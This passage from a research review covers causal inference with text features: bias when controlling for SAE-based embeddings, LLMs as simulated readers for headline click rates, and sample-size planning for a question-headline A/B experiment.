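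They tested the method on simulated outcomes with a true average effect of 5, using 200 different formulas. The table shows the average size of the error in the estimated effect.

| Controls | Gemma | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full embedding | 4.25 | 3.89 | 4.08 |
| Group averages subtracted | 1.22 | 1.44 | 1.58 |
| First component dropped | 1.18 | 1.01 | 1.13 |
| *Latents that steer poorly:* | | | |
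| Full embedding | 2.33 | 1.76 | 1.78 |
| Group averages subtracted | 0.27 | 0.47 | 379.38 |
| First component dropped | 0.62 | 1.07 | 0.80 |

Controlling for the full embedding is clearly a mistake. The corrections remove most of the error, but the remaining 1.0 to 1.6 is still a fifth to a third of the true effect. Subtracting averages sometimes fails completely for latents that steer poorly, as the Qwen result shows.

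The method would also do worse with real readers than it does in the simulation. Suppose that insults lower a civility rating by 2 points and disagreement lowers it by 1, and that 80% of the insulting replies disagree, compared with 20% of the others. The insulting replies then average 2.6 points lower than the others. An ordinary regression that controls for disagreement gives the right effect of insults, −2. But if the researcher first subtracts each group's average from the disagreement variable, the regression gives −2.6 again, because the subtraction removes the difference between the groups that the regression was meant to control for.

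Feldman and colleagues generated their outcomes from embeddings that had already gone through the subtraction, so the simulation largely leaves out this kind of bias. A plain comparison of the two groups' averages would probably have done well too, but they don't report one.

Neubrander and colleagues make the same objection to erasing all information about the group. They instead remove the words that define the feature before computing the embedding. In a review that says "I loved this book", they would remove "loved" but keep "book", because books and films may sell at different rates. In their simulations, this reduced bias compared with using the full text. The method works best when a word list defines the feature, and would be much harder to apply to a label such as "focuses on a female subject and her personal journey".

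### Randomised tests so far

No person read the 607,500 replies, so the study didn't test whether any latent changes how people respond. Nobody seems to have published a randomised experiment that uses an SAE to form a hypothesis about text, then tests it on new texts with either people or language models as readers. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (2026) suggests using SAEs to get ideas for follow-up studies with people, but calls such work "still nascent".

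The nearest example comes from ExperiGen, which doesn't use an SAE. Sengupta and colleagues worked with a large consumer brand to test one of ExperiGen's hypotheses, that sign-up forms do better if they are horizontally centred and have a soft shadow. The company split its page traffic evenly between the new design and the old one. The new design produced 15,100 sign-ups, 344% more than the 3,400 from the old one. Sengupta and colleagues believe this is the first successful deployment of its kind.

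The result shows that a machine-generated hypothesis can hold up in a real intervention. But the new design changed both the position and the shadow, so the company still doesn't know which of them mattered. The experiment also tested page layout rather than text.

*Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* used GPT-4o-mini in place of readers to test how phrasing a headline as a question affects its click rate. The model predicted the click rate of each headline ten times. Its predictions implied that questions lower the click rate by 0.045 points, which is the right direction but only about two fifths of the effect on real readers. After calibration on real click rates from other experiments, the best estimate was a drop of 0.079 points. The headlines were old, but the model didn't seem to have memorised them, since it could rarely complete them from their first four words.

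GPT-4o-mini is an old model, and current ones may predict clicks better. Calibration is a more basic problem because it relies on past experiments with people, and nobody can check in advance that it will hold for a new kind of headline. Researchers could use simulated readers to help choose which hypotheses to test, but they would still need to run the tests with real readers.

### The smallest useful experiment

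The question hypothesis is a good one to test first, because a writer can turn a question headline into a statement while keeping most of its words. For an article about a rescue, the two headlines might be "Do You Know What They Found In The Bush?" and "Here Is What They Found In The Bush". Both withhold the same information and are nearly the same length. Both should appear with the same picture.

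A language model could write the pairs. *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* (2026) uses prompts that tell a model to change a headline's style without adding or removing information, and similar instructions would work here. Having the model write both versions would be better than comparing its question with an editor's original, because any rewriting may change the tone.

The experiment needs many readers because few people click. With a click rate of $p_1$ for one version and $p_2$ for the other, the number of readers for each version is about

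$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}.$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level.

| Effect to detect | Readers per version |
|---|---|
| One more negative word (1.39% to 1.42%) | About 2.1 million |
| Question form (1.52% to 1.40%) | About 168,000 |
| A much larger effect (1.52% to 1.82%) | About 29,000 |

With Upworthy's usual 3,570 readers per version, a single experiment would have only about a 7% chance of detecting the effect of a question.

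The experiment should spread its 336,000 readers over about 47 articles, with 3,570 readers for each version of a headline. Showing everyone the same pair of headlines would test only that pair, and the two may differ in other ways. In the example, only the question contains the word "you". Using many articles would average out such incidental differences.

The effect will also vary between articles, so the experiment will need more articles. Judging from the standard error, the difference in click rate had a standard deviation of about 0.49 points across the 417 experiments with questions. Chance alone would give about 0.30, so the real variation was roughly 0.39 points, some of it due to the other differences between the headlines. If closely matched pairs reduced this variation to 0.2 points, the experiment would need about 70 articles and half a million readers in total.

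The researcher should fix these numbers in advance. Upworthy's editors watched the results as they came in and stopped each test when they were satisfied, which tends to exaggerate the winner's lead.

People whose clicks aren't being measured should check that the headlines in each pair differ in the intended way. *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2024) notes that readers can perceive a different feature from the one the researcher varied, and that asking readers about a feature may draw their attention to it and change their response.

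Half a million readers is a lot for a university study but not for a large website. Upworthy's experiments averaged about 650,000 views a day.
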